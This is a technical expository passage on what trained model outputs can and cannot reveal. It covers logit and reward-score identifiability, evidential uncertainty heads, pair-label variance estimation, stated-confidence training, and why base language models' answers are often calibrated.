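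One can check a head by writing down its expected loss and looking for two settings that differ in the quantity but have the same loss. If they exist, training does not favor either. A second check is whether the loss always falls as the quantity moves in one direction. If it does, the optimum is the same for easy and hard cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

### Logits and reward scores

The mildest case is the softmax, whose probabilities stay the same when a constant c is added to every logit. The constant multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by the total. In the Ladoga example, logits of 2.44 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" give "Yes" a probability of 0.92, and so do logits of 12.44 and 10. The log loss depends only on the probabilities, so it determines only the difference between the logits, 2.44. A higher logit for "Yes" on one question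 than on another therefore doesn't show that "Yes" is more probable there. Probabilities can be compared across questions, and so can differences between logits for the same input.

Reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings in post-training, have a similar gap. Engineers often train them on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to one prompt. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the probability that the person prefers the first answer is

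1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If people prefer the first answer 75% of the time, the log loss is lowest when the two scores differ by ln 3, about 1.10. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit perfectly, but so do 6.10 and 5. Applying the logistic function to the first answer's score alone, as if that gave the probability that the answer is good, would give 0.75 in one case and 0.998 in the other. Because people compare answers to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to each prompt's scores without changing the fit. Scores of 6 for a poem and 2 for an answer about lakes therefore don't show that the poem is the better answer, unless another part of training ties the two scales together.

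### One value for a chess position

With logits, the reader can recover what the loss did fix. A single value for a board game can lose the information for good. Programs in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, use a network with a value head, which estimates how a game will end. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, squared error trains the head to output the mean result,

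v = W − L

where W, D and L are the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. An output of 0 fits a certain draw, an even chance of winning and losing, and everything in between, such as W = L = 0.25 with D = 0.5. An output of 0.2 allows any winning probability from 0.2, with no risk of losing, to 0.6, with a 40% risk. More training doesn't help, because all these cases have the same best output.

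Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, once had such a head. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that its earlier network gave a single value through tanh, a function whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, while its newer network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the old value is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The book calls it the winning probability, which is correct only when draws are impossible. In a completely drawn endgame, the rescaled value is 0.5, although neither player can win.

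The three-way head removes the ambiguity. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023), which credits the idea to Henrik Forstén, trains it with the log loss, which fixes all three probabilities. This matters if the scoring changes. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) computes a position's worth from a three-way head under the standard rule of 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, and notes that some tournaments have used football's rule of 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw. A certain draw and an even gamble between winning and losing are both worth half a point under the standard rule, but under the football rule the draw is worth 1 point and the gamble 1.5. A user can redo the calculation from the three probabilities but not from a single 0.

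A head can also hold a quantity that the rest of the program discards. Leela chooses moves by searching possible continuations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a search in which the program subtracts the loss probability from the win probability at each new position and averages only that number into its evaluation of earlier moves. A certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing both contribute 0. So the draw probability is a trained output, but we would need separate evidence to show that it guides play.

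### Heads that report doubt about a probability

A probability of 0.5 can arise in two ways. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, so that half of all patients with such a scan need a cast. Or an expert may be able to tell from the scan whether a cast is needed, but the model can't. Researchers call uncertainty in the outcome itself aleatoric, and uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic. A better model would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty, but an ordinary classifier outputs 0.5 in both cases.

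Evidential deep learning is a popular attempt to separate the two with one network. Instead of a probability θ, the network outputs a distribution over possible values of θ, called a second-order distribution. For yes-or-no questions this is usually a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β. Its mean and variance are

m = α / (α + β)

Var(θ) = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1)

Users often read the sum of a Beta distribution's parameters, α + β, as an amount of evidence. Beta(7,3) then looks like the opinion of someone who has seen ten similar cases, and Beta(700,300) like the opinion of someone who has seen a thousand. Both have a mean of 0.7, but Beta(7,3) puts 95% of its mass between about 0.40 and 0.93, and Beta(700,300) between about 0.67 and 0.73. With more than two classes, the Dirichlet distribution plays the same role.

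Whether training can produce such a difference depends on the loss. Each scan in the training data has one label, a 1 or a 0, but not the true probability. There are two common ways to score a Beta distribution against such a label.

The simpler way is to average θ first and then apply the loss to the mean. That mean, α/(α + β), is the probability the distribution assigns to a label of 1, so the loss depends on the parameters only through this ratio. Multiplying both parameters by 100 increases the apparent evidence a hundredfold but leaves the loss on every label unchanged, so the spread is not identifiable.

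The alternative applies the loss to each possible θ and then averages the losses. If the true probability is p, the expected squared loss is

p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + Var(θ)

The new term is the variance of the Beta distribution itself, so this loss is always lower for a narrower spread. The table shows both losses at p = 0.7.

| Distribution | Standard deviation | Squared loss of the mean | Average squared loss |
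|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(7,3) | 0.138 | 0.2100 | 0.2291 |
| Beta(70,30) | 0.046 | 0.2100 | 0.2121 |
| Beta(700,300) | 0.014 | 0.2100 | 0.2102 |
| All mass on 0.7 | 0 | 0.2100 | **0.2100** |

The optimum is a point mass, a distribution with all its weight on one value, and it is the same whether the training set has ten examples or ten million. The average log loss also falls as the distribution narrows around the same mean, from 0.664 for Beta(7,3) to 0.611 for Beta(700,300). Any loss that is convex in the probability has a point-mass optimum, because its average over several values can't be less than the loss at their mean.

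### Why no other loss repairs the spread

Perhaps a cleverer loss would reward an honest spread. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether there could be a scoring rule for second-order distributions that works as the Brier and log losses do for probabilities. A short argument shows that no strictly proper one exists if it sees a single label per input. Suppose a forecaster's real opinion about θ is a distribution with mean m, and the forecaster reports some distribution R. The expected loss by the forecaster's own lights is

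m · L(R, 1) + (1 − m) · L(R, 0)

The forecaster's opinion affects the expected loss only through m, so forecasters with opinions Beta(7,3) and Beta(700,300) expect the same loss from any given report. A strictly proper rule would have to make each of them prefer reporting their own distribution to reporting the other's, which is impossible when their expected losses are the same for every report.

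Bengs and colleagues reach this conclusion with a longer argument. They prove that rules in certain broad families fail, for both classification and regression, and they acknowledge that their two classification cases aren't exhaustive. They overstate one of those cases, claiming that a continuous loss can't be proper if it always improves as the mean moves towards the correct class. The squared loss of the mean with two classes is a counterexample. It is proper, because an honest report is always among the best, but it isn't strictly proper, because Beta(7,3) and Beta(700,300) have the same mean and get the same score.

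They attribute the failure to the loss, which compares a distribution over probabilities with an outcome when it would need to compare it with probabilities. From this they infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, meaning that it must start from a prior (an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which probabilities are plausible), and that the prior will influence the reported uncertainty.

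### What evidential networks do in practice

An optimum matters only if training gets near it. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) tested this against an explicit standard, which they call the reference distribution. It is the distribution of predictions for one input that would result from drawing many fresh training sets of the same size and training an ordinary network on each. They think an evidential network should report this distribution. Because it depends on the choice of network and training method, they don't treat it as the one true measure of ignorance.

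In their classification experiment, each input was a number between 0 and 0.5, and the true probability of label 1 varied with the input from 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers built the reference distribution by redrawing the training data 100 times, and trained evidential networks on sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. When the loss averaged over θ, the networks output very narrow distributions, as expected from the derivation above. In 40 further runs on one set of 1,000 examples, α and β were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. When the loss used only the mean, runs that differed only in their random starting values ended with very different α and β.

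Most evidential methods add a penalty that keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow. A common one is λ times the distance of the Beta distribution from a uniform distribution, where the engineer chooses λ. For the averaged squared loss and a fairly narrow distribution, the part of the objective that depends on the variance V is about

V − (λ/2) ln V

The slope is zero at V = λ/2, so the best variance is 0.005 when λ = 0.01, which gives roughly Beta(29,12), and 0.0005 when λ = 0.001, which gives roughly Beta(293,126). The objective adds the penalty once per training example, so the number of examples cancels out. A hundred similar scans therefore lead to the same spread as a million, and the apparent amount of evidence reflects the engineer's choice of λ.

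Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. Their theorem is fairly weak, since it shows only that some penalty strength and some input produce a mismatch with the reference distribution. Their simulations are stronger evidence, because the distance from the reference stayed fairly large across six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, both in regions with training data and in regions without.

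They also found that the identifiability problem doesn't arise for counts, such as accidents per month. The usual evidential head for counts outputs a Gamma distribution over the average rate. Different parameters predict different patterns of counts, so the data can determine the parameters. But the best parameters are those that best fit the scatter of the counts, and nothing makes them match the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

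### The reply that the spread is a useful heuristic

Evidential methods remain in use because they often give sensible-looking results, which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) sets out to explain. In evidential regression, the network predicts a continuous quantity and outputs four parameters, from which users compute an aleatoric and an epistemic variance. One parameter, ν, sets the aleatoric share of their sum at ν/(1 + ν). At ν = 1 the shares are equal, and at ν = 0.01 about 99% of the variance counts as epistemic. The data fix the sum but not the split, because the network can change ν and adjust another parameter to keep the predicted distribution of outcomes the same.

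Meinert and colleagues trained 50 small networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with x between −4 and 4 and added noise with a standard deviation of 3. The networks' estimates of epistemic uncertainty were high outside that range, where there was no training data. The sum of the epistemic and noise estimates was about right, but the noise estimate was no more than about 0.7 because the penalty had pushed most of the variance into the epistemic share.

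Meinert and colleagues traced the pattern to the speed of learning. Where the network's early predictions are far off, the penalty pushes ν down faster, and ν then tends to stay low. The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore mostly reflects how quickly the network fit each region. They call the method "a heuristic rather than an exact uncertainty quantification" and conclude that only relative values are meaningful.

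For some uses, relative values are enough. A hospital that wants to send the 5% least familiar scans to a specialist needs only a ranking. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential methods do well at spotting unusual inputs. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, take the same view of their own system. It predicts clicks on search results by multiplying the position's visibility by the item's relevance, with a Beta distribution for each factor. They prove that the likelihood of the click data is highest when these distributions all shrink to points, but they keep the method as a heuristic. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) seeks a less heuristic approach and derives a training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing ignorance.

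The heuristic defence doesn't justify taking the numbers literally. If an evidential head outputs Beta(7,3), a reader can't conclude that the true probability has a 95% chance of lying between 0.40 and 0.93, or that the model is unsure in any absolute sense.

### A calibration test that any spread can pass

If training doesn't determine the spread, it might still be possible to check it afterwards. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration. The test groups together all inputs for which the model reports the same second-order distribution. Let f be the share of inputs in a group that have label 1. The model is epistemically calibrated if, for every group, the average squared distance between f and a value drawn from the reported distribution equals that distribution's variance.

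This seems to compare a reported spread with an observed one. But the average squared distance always equals

Var(θ) + (f − m)²

It matches the reported variance exactly when f = m, whatever the variance is. If 70% of the inputs in each group have label 1, Beta(7,3) and Beta(700,300) both pass the test. A model that reported a standard deviation of 0.014 for every input would also pass, as long as its means were right. Hoarau proves that the condition on squared distances is equivalent to the condition on means, and that in a calibrated model the spread adds no information about the label beyond the mean. Yet the paper presents the test as showing whether epistemic uncertainty "faithfully reflects" the error of the model's predictions.

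The test can still find faults that ordinary calibration misses. For example, inputs with a mean of 0.7 might have label 1 60% of the time when the spread is wide and 80% of the time when it is narrow. In Hoarau's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, random forests did worst among the methods the test was designed for, and two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well. Hoarau did not test evidential networks. Good scores on the test are evidence about the means within groups, but not about whether the spreads are the right size.

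### What a second label adds

The impossibility argument assumed one label per input. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) showed that a second, independent label for each input can distinguish cases that look the same with only one. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of heads for a large group of coins that it can't tell apart. The coins might all be fair, or half might always land heads and half always land tails. Single flips come up heads half the time in either case, but two flips of the same coin give two heads a quarter of the time in the first case and half the time in the second.

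In general, if θ is the true probability for an input, two independent labels are both 1 with probability θ². Averaged over the inputs that the model treats alike, this gives

P(both 1) − P(1)² = E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ)

The variance can now be computed from observable data. It is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coins and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the biased ones. Two labels for the same scan disagree 38.2% of the time if the true probabilities in a group of scans are spread like Beta(7,3), and 42.0% of the time if they are spread like Beta(700,300). Telling these rates apart takes about a thousand pairs of labels.

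Johnson and colleagues therefore train a network to predict both labels with the ordinary log loss. They let it see one label while it predicts the other, which they call cheating. If the network already has the right probability, the extra label is no help. If its prediction moves a lot, it was lumping together inputs with different probabilities. For a label y, the estimated variance is

P(y) × (P(y again, given y) − P(y))

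The researchers prove that a network is calibrated on pairs if and only if this estimate and its predicted probability are both right on average within each group of inputs it treats alike. Calibration on pairs therefore lets them bound the network's errors. For example, if a group has an average probability of 0.7 and an estimated variance of 0.0002, at least 95% of its inputs have a true probability within about 0.065 of 0.7.

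The test used CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each photograph, so the true spread of human labels is nearly known. The table compares the variance each method predicted with its squared error, summed over the ten classes. For a good method, the two numbers are similar. The harder version of the test adds classes and scrambles the middle of each picture.

| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
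|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair predictor | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Eight networks, compared | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| All uncertainty counted as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The evidential network's error was about eight times what it predicted, and its predicted variance fell on the harder version. It was less accurate than the other classifiers, at 88.5% against roughly 94%, so its poor results may come partly from a bad fit. The eight networks predicted the same variance on both versions, although their error nearly tripled, because they largely gave the same wrong probabilities.

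The method also works for text. When asked about digit 5641 of π, a language model may give "That is 7" a low probability because it hasn't learned the digit, or because many other replies are also true. Johnson and colleagues trained a small model on such requests, each paired with two randomly chosen true answers. They divided an answer's probability by its probability when the same answer already appeared in the input. Suppose the model has learned the digit and gives "That is 7" a probability of 0.1. An earlier copy of the answer shouldn't change that, so the ratio is 1. If the model hasn't learned the digit, the earlier copy might raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.1, for a ratio of 0.1. For a calibrated model, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of false answers, and the observed share was generally a little below it. The method sometimes failed on malformed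 answers, for which the ratio could reach about 10,000 even though it should never exceed 1.

These results qualify the conclusion of Bengs and colleagues that epistemic uncertainty needs a prior. Pairs of labels determine the variance of the true probability θ among inputs that the model fails to distinguish, and they do so without a prior. But this isn't quite the variation between training sets that Jürgens and colleagues take as their reference, and the variance alone doesn't determine the whole shape of the distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to k labels per input, which determine the first k moments (the averages of θ, θ², ..., θᵏ), and prove that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

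The second label must be drawn independently for the same input. Two doctors can read one X-ray independently, but whether a patient recovers can be observed only once. Copying the single label doesn't help, because the copies always agree. A group with an average probability of 0.7 would then always show a variance of 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21, as if all its uncertainty were ignorance. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which applies pair prediction to continuous quantities, also proves that training with one sample per input can recover only the total uncertainty.

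### ConfTuner and the distribution over confidence tokens

Language models can have the same kind of degenerate head when they state their confidence. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to end its answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. Before the model writes that number, its softmax gives a probability qᵢ to each possible number i. A user might take this distribution for a second-order one, in which a peak at 70 means a firm 70% and a spread from 40 to 95 means a vague estimate.

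Their loss, the tokenized Brier score, is the average Brier loss over the numbers that the model might write:

Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability η of being right, the expected loss is

η(1 − η) + Σᵢ qᵢ (i/100 − η)²

Any probability on a number away from η adds to the loss. With η = 0.7, putting all the probability on 70 gives a loss of 0.21, while splitting it evenly between 60 and 80 gives 0.22. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to η, and they build this into their definition of a proper scoring rule for stated confidence. At the optimum, the model gives "70" a token probability of 1 whether the 70% rests on much evidence or little. Applying the Brier loss to the average number instead would no longer favor putting all the probability on one number, but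 it would leave the spread undetermined, as with the Beta distribution.

None of this counts against the number that the model writes, which ConfTuner is meant to improve. Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions each and tested them on five sets of questions. The average expected calibration error of the stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral, and from 0.38 to only 0.29 for Qwen. The Qwen result suggests that training can stop well short of the optimum, so a real model may still spread its probability over several numbers. But nothing in the loss makes that remaining spread reflect doubt, so a user who asks for the confidence twenty times and always gets "70" shouldn't conclude from the repetition that the 70% is well founded.

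## What a pretrained language model's token probabilities are about

The first two questions have favorable answers for a base model's token probabilities, because the log loss is strictly proper and a softmax can approximate any distribution over the next token as closely as needed. The output with the lowest expected loss is therefore a true probability, but it is a probability of text. It is the share of texts in the training population, among those that begin the same way, that continue with a given token.

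If 92 out of 100 texts that ask whether Lake Ladoga is larger than Lake Onega continue with "Yes", the model's best output for "Yes" is 0.92. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a full stop follows "Yes" half the time, the answer "Yes." has a probability of 0.46. The lakes are the same size in all 100 texts, so the 92-to-8 split comes from who writes about them, what those people know, and whether they say it.

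### Three probabilities for one coin

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a language model gives "heads" a probability. At least three different values could be correct, depending on what the model is supposed to estimate:

- **How people write.** If 80% of texts that begin "I tossed the coin and it landed on" continue with "heads", the best output for a text predictor is 0.8. Wagner and Abend cite work by Gupta and colleagues which found that models generally lean towards heads even when the prompt says the coin is fair.
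- **What a good guesser would answer.** Someone who has to call the toss and wants to be right should say "heads" every time, which is a probability of 1. This guesser is right 60% of the time. One who says "heads" in a random 60% of cases is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.
- **How the coin falls.** The probability of the event itself is 0.6.

A small change in a prompt can replace one of these targets with another. Given the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", a base model should give "are" a probability equal to how often it comes next in text. If the prompt instead quotes the sentence and asks which word is most likely to follow, the most common word should get a probability close to 1, because a good answerer names it every time. Hu and Levy wrote that a perfect model would give identical probabilities in both cases, and Wagner and Abend criticise them for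 this.

### When text frequencies match event frequencies

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and every writer sees the toss and always reports the result, then 60% of the texts will say "heads", and the probability of the text will equal that of the event. The two can differ when people mention some things less often than others, which researchers call reporting bias. For example, Wagner and Abend cite a finding by Paik and colleagues that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

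Suppose that 90 bananas in 100 are yellow and 10 are green, and that writers mention the colour of 5% of the yellow ones and half of the green ones. The odds of "yellow" against "green" in text are then

(90 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.5) = 0.9

A perfect model of this text gives "green" a probability of 0.53, although only one banana in ten is green. More text of the same kind would confirm the figure. Correcting it requires knowing how often writers who describe a banana of a given colour mention that colour, and the text doesn't record the colours they left out. The same model may well say "yellow" when a user asks what colour bananas are, because people who answer that question name the usual colour.

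Writers may also have to guess. For this case, Wagner and Abend average over the rules that a writer might use to turn an estimate into a guess, weighting each rule by how common it is. Suppose all writers know the coin's bias. Three quarters of them always name the likelier side, and the rest say "heads" in a random 60% of cases. The text probability of "heads" is then

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9

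The token probability would be 0.6 if writers had a correct estimate and guessed at random in proportion to it. Guessing this way is a poor strategy for anyone who wants to be right. Other combinations of estimate and guessing strategy could also give 0.6, but only by coincidence.

Sometimes many writers are wrong. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers "Earth is round" 80% of the time, "Earth is flat" 10% of the time and "Not sure" otherwise, with percentages based on a 2022 survey of American adults. The 10% may be an accurate estimate of how many people think the Earth is flat, but it is a bad estimate of the probability that they are right.

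### One answer in many wordings

Even writers who know the answer and state it will use different words. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt might give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a rewording with the same information might give them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total probability of the urgent answer is 0.60 both times.

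This splitting can make a wrong answer the most probable text. If three wordings of the right answer have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and a wrong answer with only one natural wording has 0.40, the most probable text is wrong even though the right answer has a total probability of 0.60. Researchers call this surface-form competition.

Adding up the probabilities of different wordings solves the problem when it is clear which wordings belong together, but often it isn't clear. Wagner and Abend ask how to group "probably heads", and a longer answer may make several claims at once. The total is also still a probability of text. In Dixon's example, wordings that call a patient's condition urgent might have a total probability of 0.60 when the probability that the condition is urgent, given the evidence, is only 0.51. Dixon estimates how to correct the total using cases where the right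 probability is available from another source, then tests the correction on new cases. The corrected probabilities changed little when he paraphrased the prompt, but they still depended on the order in which the prompt presented the evidence.

### Writing the probability into the answer

Wagner and Abend conclude that a user who wants the probability of an event should have the model write it out, as in "heads, 60%". They call this second-order prediction. In the abstract of *Position: Express Your Doubts*, as listed by the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they describe it as the "only theoretically sound method". In the full text, they make an exception for a separate estimator trained to output probabilities.

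Their argument uses the good guesser again. A guesser asked to call the toss is most accurate by always answering "heads", which hides the 60% chance of heads. If the guesser is instead asked for the probability, the most accurate answer is "60%", so trying to be right no longer distorts the number. The number is also directly about the event, so nobody has to add up the probabilities of different wordings.

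They concede that models often write poorly calibrated numbers, and that listing every option with its probability is impractical for long outputs such as stories. They regard these as weaknesses of current models that better training could fix. But a text predictor's preference for "heads" would remain until someone changed the training data or the loss.

This defence works less well for a base model. The characters in "60%" are tokens too, and pretraining rewards predicting the numbers that people write. If writers like round figures, or write "99%" for anything they expect, the best text predictor copies them. Written probabilities become sound through further training that grades them against outcomes, as ConfTuner does with the Brier loss. Token probabilities can also be corrected against a reference, and in Dixon's experiments with two models the corrected ones did better than the printed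 numbers. The word "only" in the ICML abstract is therefore too strong, although the exception in the full text arguably covers Dixon's method, since his correction is a separately fitted estimator.

### Credence as a share of assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, take the opposite approach and define a model's credence by its token probabilities. To find the credence in a proposition p, one asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all replies that affirm it, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". Call this total as(p), and call the total for all replies that deny it ds(p). Then

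cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The division removes replies that avoid the question, such as "As an AI language model I cannot address issues of this nature". Hofweber and colleagues suggest a practical approximation that counts only "yes" and "no".

This calculation gave the 0.96 for Ladoga. Keeling and Street object that it leaves out hedged replies such as "probably", but Hofweber and colleagues give a reason to exclude them. A speaker should say "I am certain" only when their credence is high, and to check whether a model follows this rule, an observer must measure its credence without counting such phrases. That is a fair reason, but the formula then leaves out most of a cautious model's output.

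Suppose a model has learned that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a user asks, "Is it the case that the coin will land heads?" The model gives "Probably" a probability of 0.70, "Yes" 0.18, "No" 0.02 and all other replies 0.10. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No" gives a credence in heads of 0.18/0.20, or 0.9, even though the model has learned a frequency of 60%. The credence is too high because writers who answer with a plain "Yes" or "No" mostly name the likelier side.

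Next the user asks, "Is it the case that the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads?", and the model gives "Yes" 0.95 and "No" 0.05, for a credence of 0.95. Someone who is 95% sure of that chance, and has no other information about the toss, should have a credence in heads between 0.57 and 0.62, but the formula gives 0.9 for heads.

Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the model in the coin example is incoherent. They say something similar about negation, since their definition allows credences in p and not-p that don't add up to 1, but they count this against the model's rationality. But the model in the coin example has made no mistake, because it has the right information about the coin and predicts people's replies correctly. The mistake is in reading the balance between "yes" and "no" as a strength of belief when the people who write such replies were guessing.

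They do argue that a model that aims at truth should have coherent credences. Suppose its credence is 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in not-heads. Its two Brier losses add up to 0.45 if the coin lands heads and 0.65 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower these totals to 0.405 and 0.605, so they are better however the coin lands. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower total loss in every possible outcome.

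Hofweber and colleagues, however, do not think the definition gives a base model credences. They hold that a false belief is defective even if it is useful, whereas an internal state of a base model works as it should if it helps predict text, whether or not it is true. They conclude that purely pretrained models generally have no beliefs for the definition to measure. Models might acquire beliefs through further training that rewards truthfulness, training text that engineers chose for its truth, or input from a camera. Herrmann and Levinstein's point that humans can track the truth even though they evolved counts against this argument. Hofweber and colleagues also limit the definition to "revealed belief", because it fails for a model that can lie.

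They distinguish being 99% sure that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is. This distinction also affects Wagner and Abend's proposal. When a model writes "60%" for the coin, the output is a claim about a chance, which the model might believe firmly or weakly. So a written probability can be an accurate estimate without showing how strongly the model believes anything.

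### Why the answers can be calibrated anyway

Although token probabilities concern text, a base model's answers to factual questions are often calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation and proves part of it.

They first group answers by meaning. A function sorts every possible text into a class, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its texts. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Calibration here concerns only that confidence, so a calibrated model's probabilities for less likely answers, such as 0.2 for Rome, could still be badly off.

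Pretraining never mentions these classes, but the loss still depends on them. Take all the questions on which the model's confidence is c, and let a be the share on which its answer is right. Now multiply the probability of every text in the top class by eᵗ, and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. The rescaling divides every probability by 1 − c + c·eᵗ, which adds the logarithm of that number to the loss. When the correct text is in the top class, which happens with frequency a, the multiplication also takes t off the loss. The average change in the loss is

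ln(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − a·t

At t = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a. If the model is overconfident, c is larger than a, and a slightly negative t lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, a slightly positive t does. If c equals a, no value of t lowers the loss, because the expression is convex and its minimum is at t = 0.

Suppose the model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. The best re-weighting multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by about 0.64 and then renormalizes, which brings the confidence down to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023 per answer. The wordings keep their relative shares, so it doesn't matter how the training text phrases the answer. If the model were right on 65% of the questions, the loss would fall by only about 0.006, so the training pressure to remove small errors is much weaker.

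Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers if and only if no re-weighting of this kind, with a separate t for each level of confidence, lowers the loss. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if such re-weighting could lower its loss only slightly.

### What the model must be able to predict

The equivalence holds for any grouping of texts, even a pointless one such as by number of letters. The researchers need two more steps to explain why base models are calibrated by meaning, and they have not fully proved either.

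One assumption is that pretraining has already made any easily learned change that would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues proved a weaker claim, roughly that if a small network can represent a set of changes, the best network of a slightly larger size has almost nothing to gain from them. Real training may not find that best network.

The remaining step concerns when a re-weighting is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to become less confident in Paris it has to start adjusting at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the re-weighting multiplies the probability of each possible next token, before rescaling, by

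1 + (eᵗ − 1)·g

where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if the model writes that token. Take eᵗ = 0.64 and a model that is 70% confident in Paris. For "Paris" as the first token, g is 1 and the factor is 0.64. For "Rome", g is 0 and the factor is 1. For "The", which might begin "The capital of France is Paris" or "The capital of France is Rome", g might be 0.7, which gives a factor of 0.75. So the model has to know how a sentence that begins with "The" is likely to end before it has written the rest. It also needs its overall confidence at the start, because that determines t.

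Given these probabilities, a small addition to the network can provably represent the re-weighting, but there is no proof that training would learn it. The researchers conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on a type of question if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The model doesn't have to predict the right answer, so one can test this condition without an answer key. The condition also simplifies the theory by checking only the moment before the first token, whereas the proof uses the probabilities at every point in the answer.

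### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). Each prompt began with five example questions and answers, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after reasoning step by step.

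For each question, they drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. In mathematics they mostly compared the final results by fixed rules, and elsewhere a language model did the grouping. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. With 50 answers, a share of 70% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the method measures average confidence over many questions more precisely than confidence on any single one.

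Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they wrote a single word or a sentence. Size made little difference, and some models with under a billion parameters did well. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its sampled answers also vary more. The researchers contrast this with image classifiers, which are sometimes severely overconfident. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise, while developers of classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves, even if the loss rises.

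When base models reasoned before answering, they became underconfident on both sets of mathematics questions. On GSM8K, a model's most common answer was almost always right, but the model often gave other answers too. For example, it might answer "72" 30 times out of 50 and make many different mistakes in the other 20. Its confidence is then 60%, although answers like this are right nearly every time. The same models were calibrated when they answered mathematics questions directly, so the subject didn't cause the underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model that reasons can't predict its final answer until it has finished reasoning, so their condition fails.

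The theory allows for miscalibration here but doesn't predict its direction. In writing about groups of human judges, Wagner and Abend mention a reason to expect underconfidence. If judges make independent mistakes, the majority is right more often than a single judge, so the share of votes understates the probability that the majority is right. The seven yeses in ten for Ladoga also came after some reasoning, so they can't be read directly as a 70% probability.

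To test the condition itself, Nakkiran and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of parameters added to a model, for five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter had to produce the final answer its model would give to a GSM8K question, without writing out any reasoning or the rest of the sentence. The researchers then measured how far the adapter's distribution of answers was from the model's own. They did this for each model in three answering styles, for a total of 15 comparisons.

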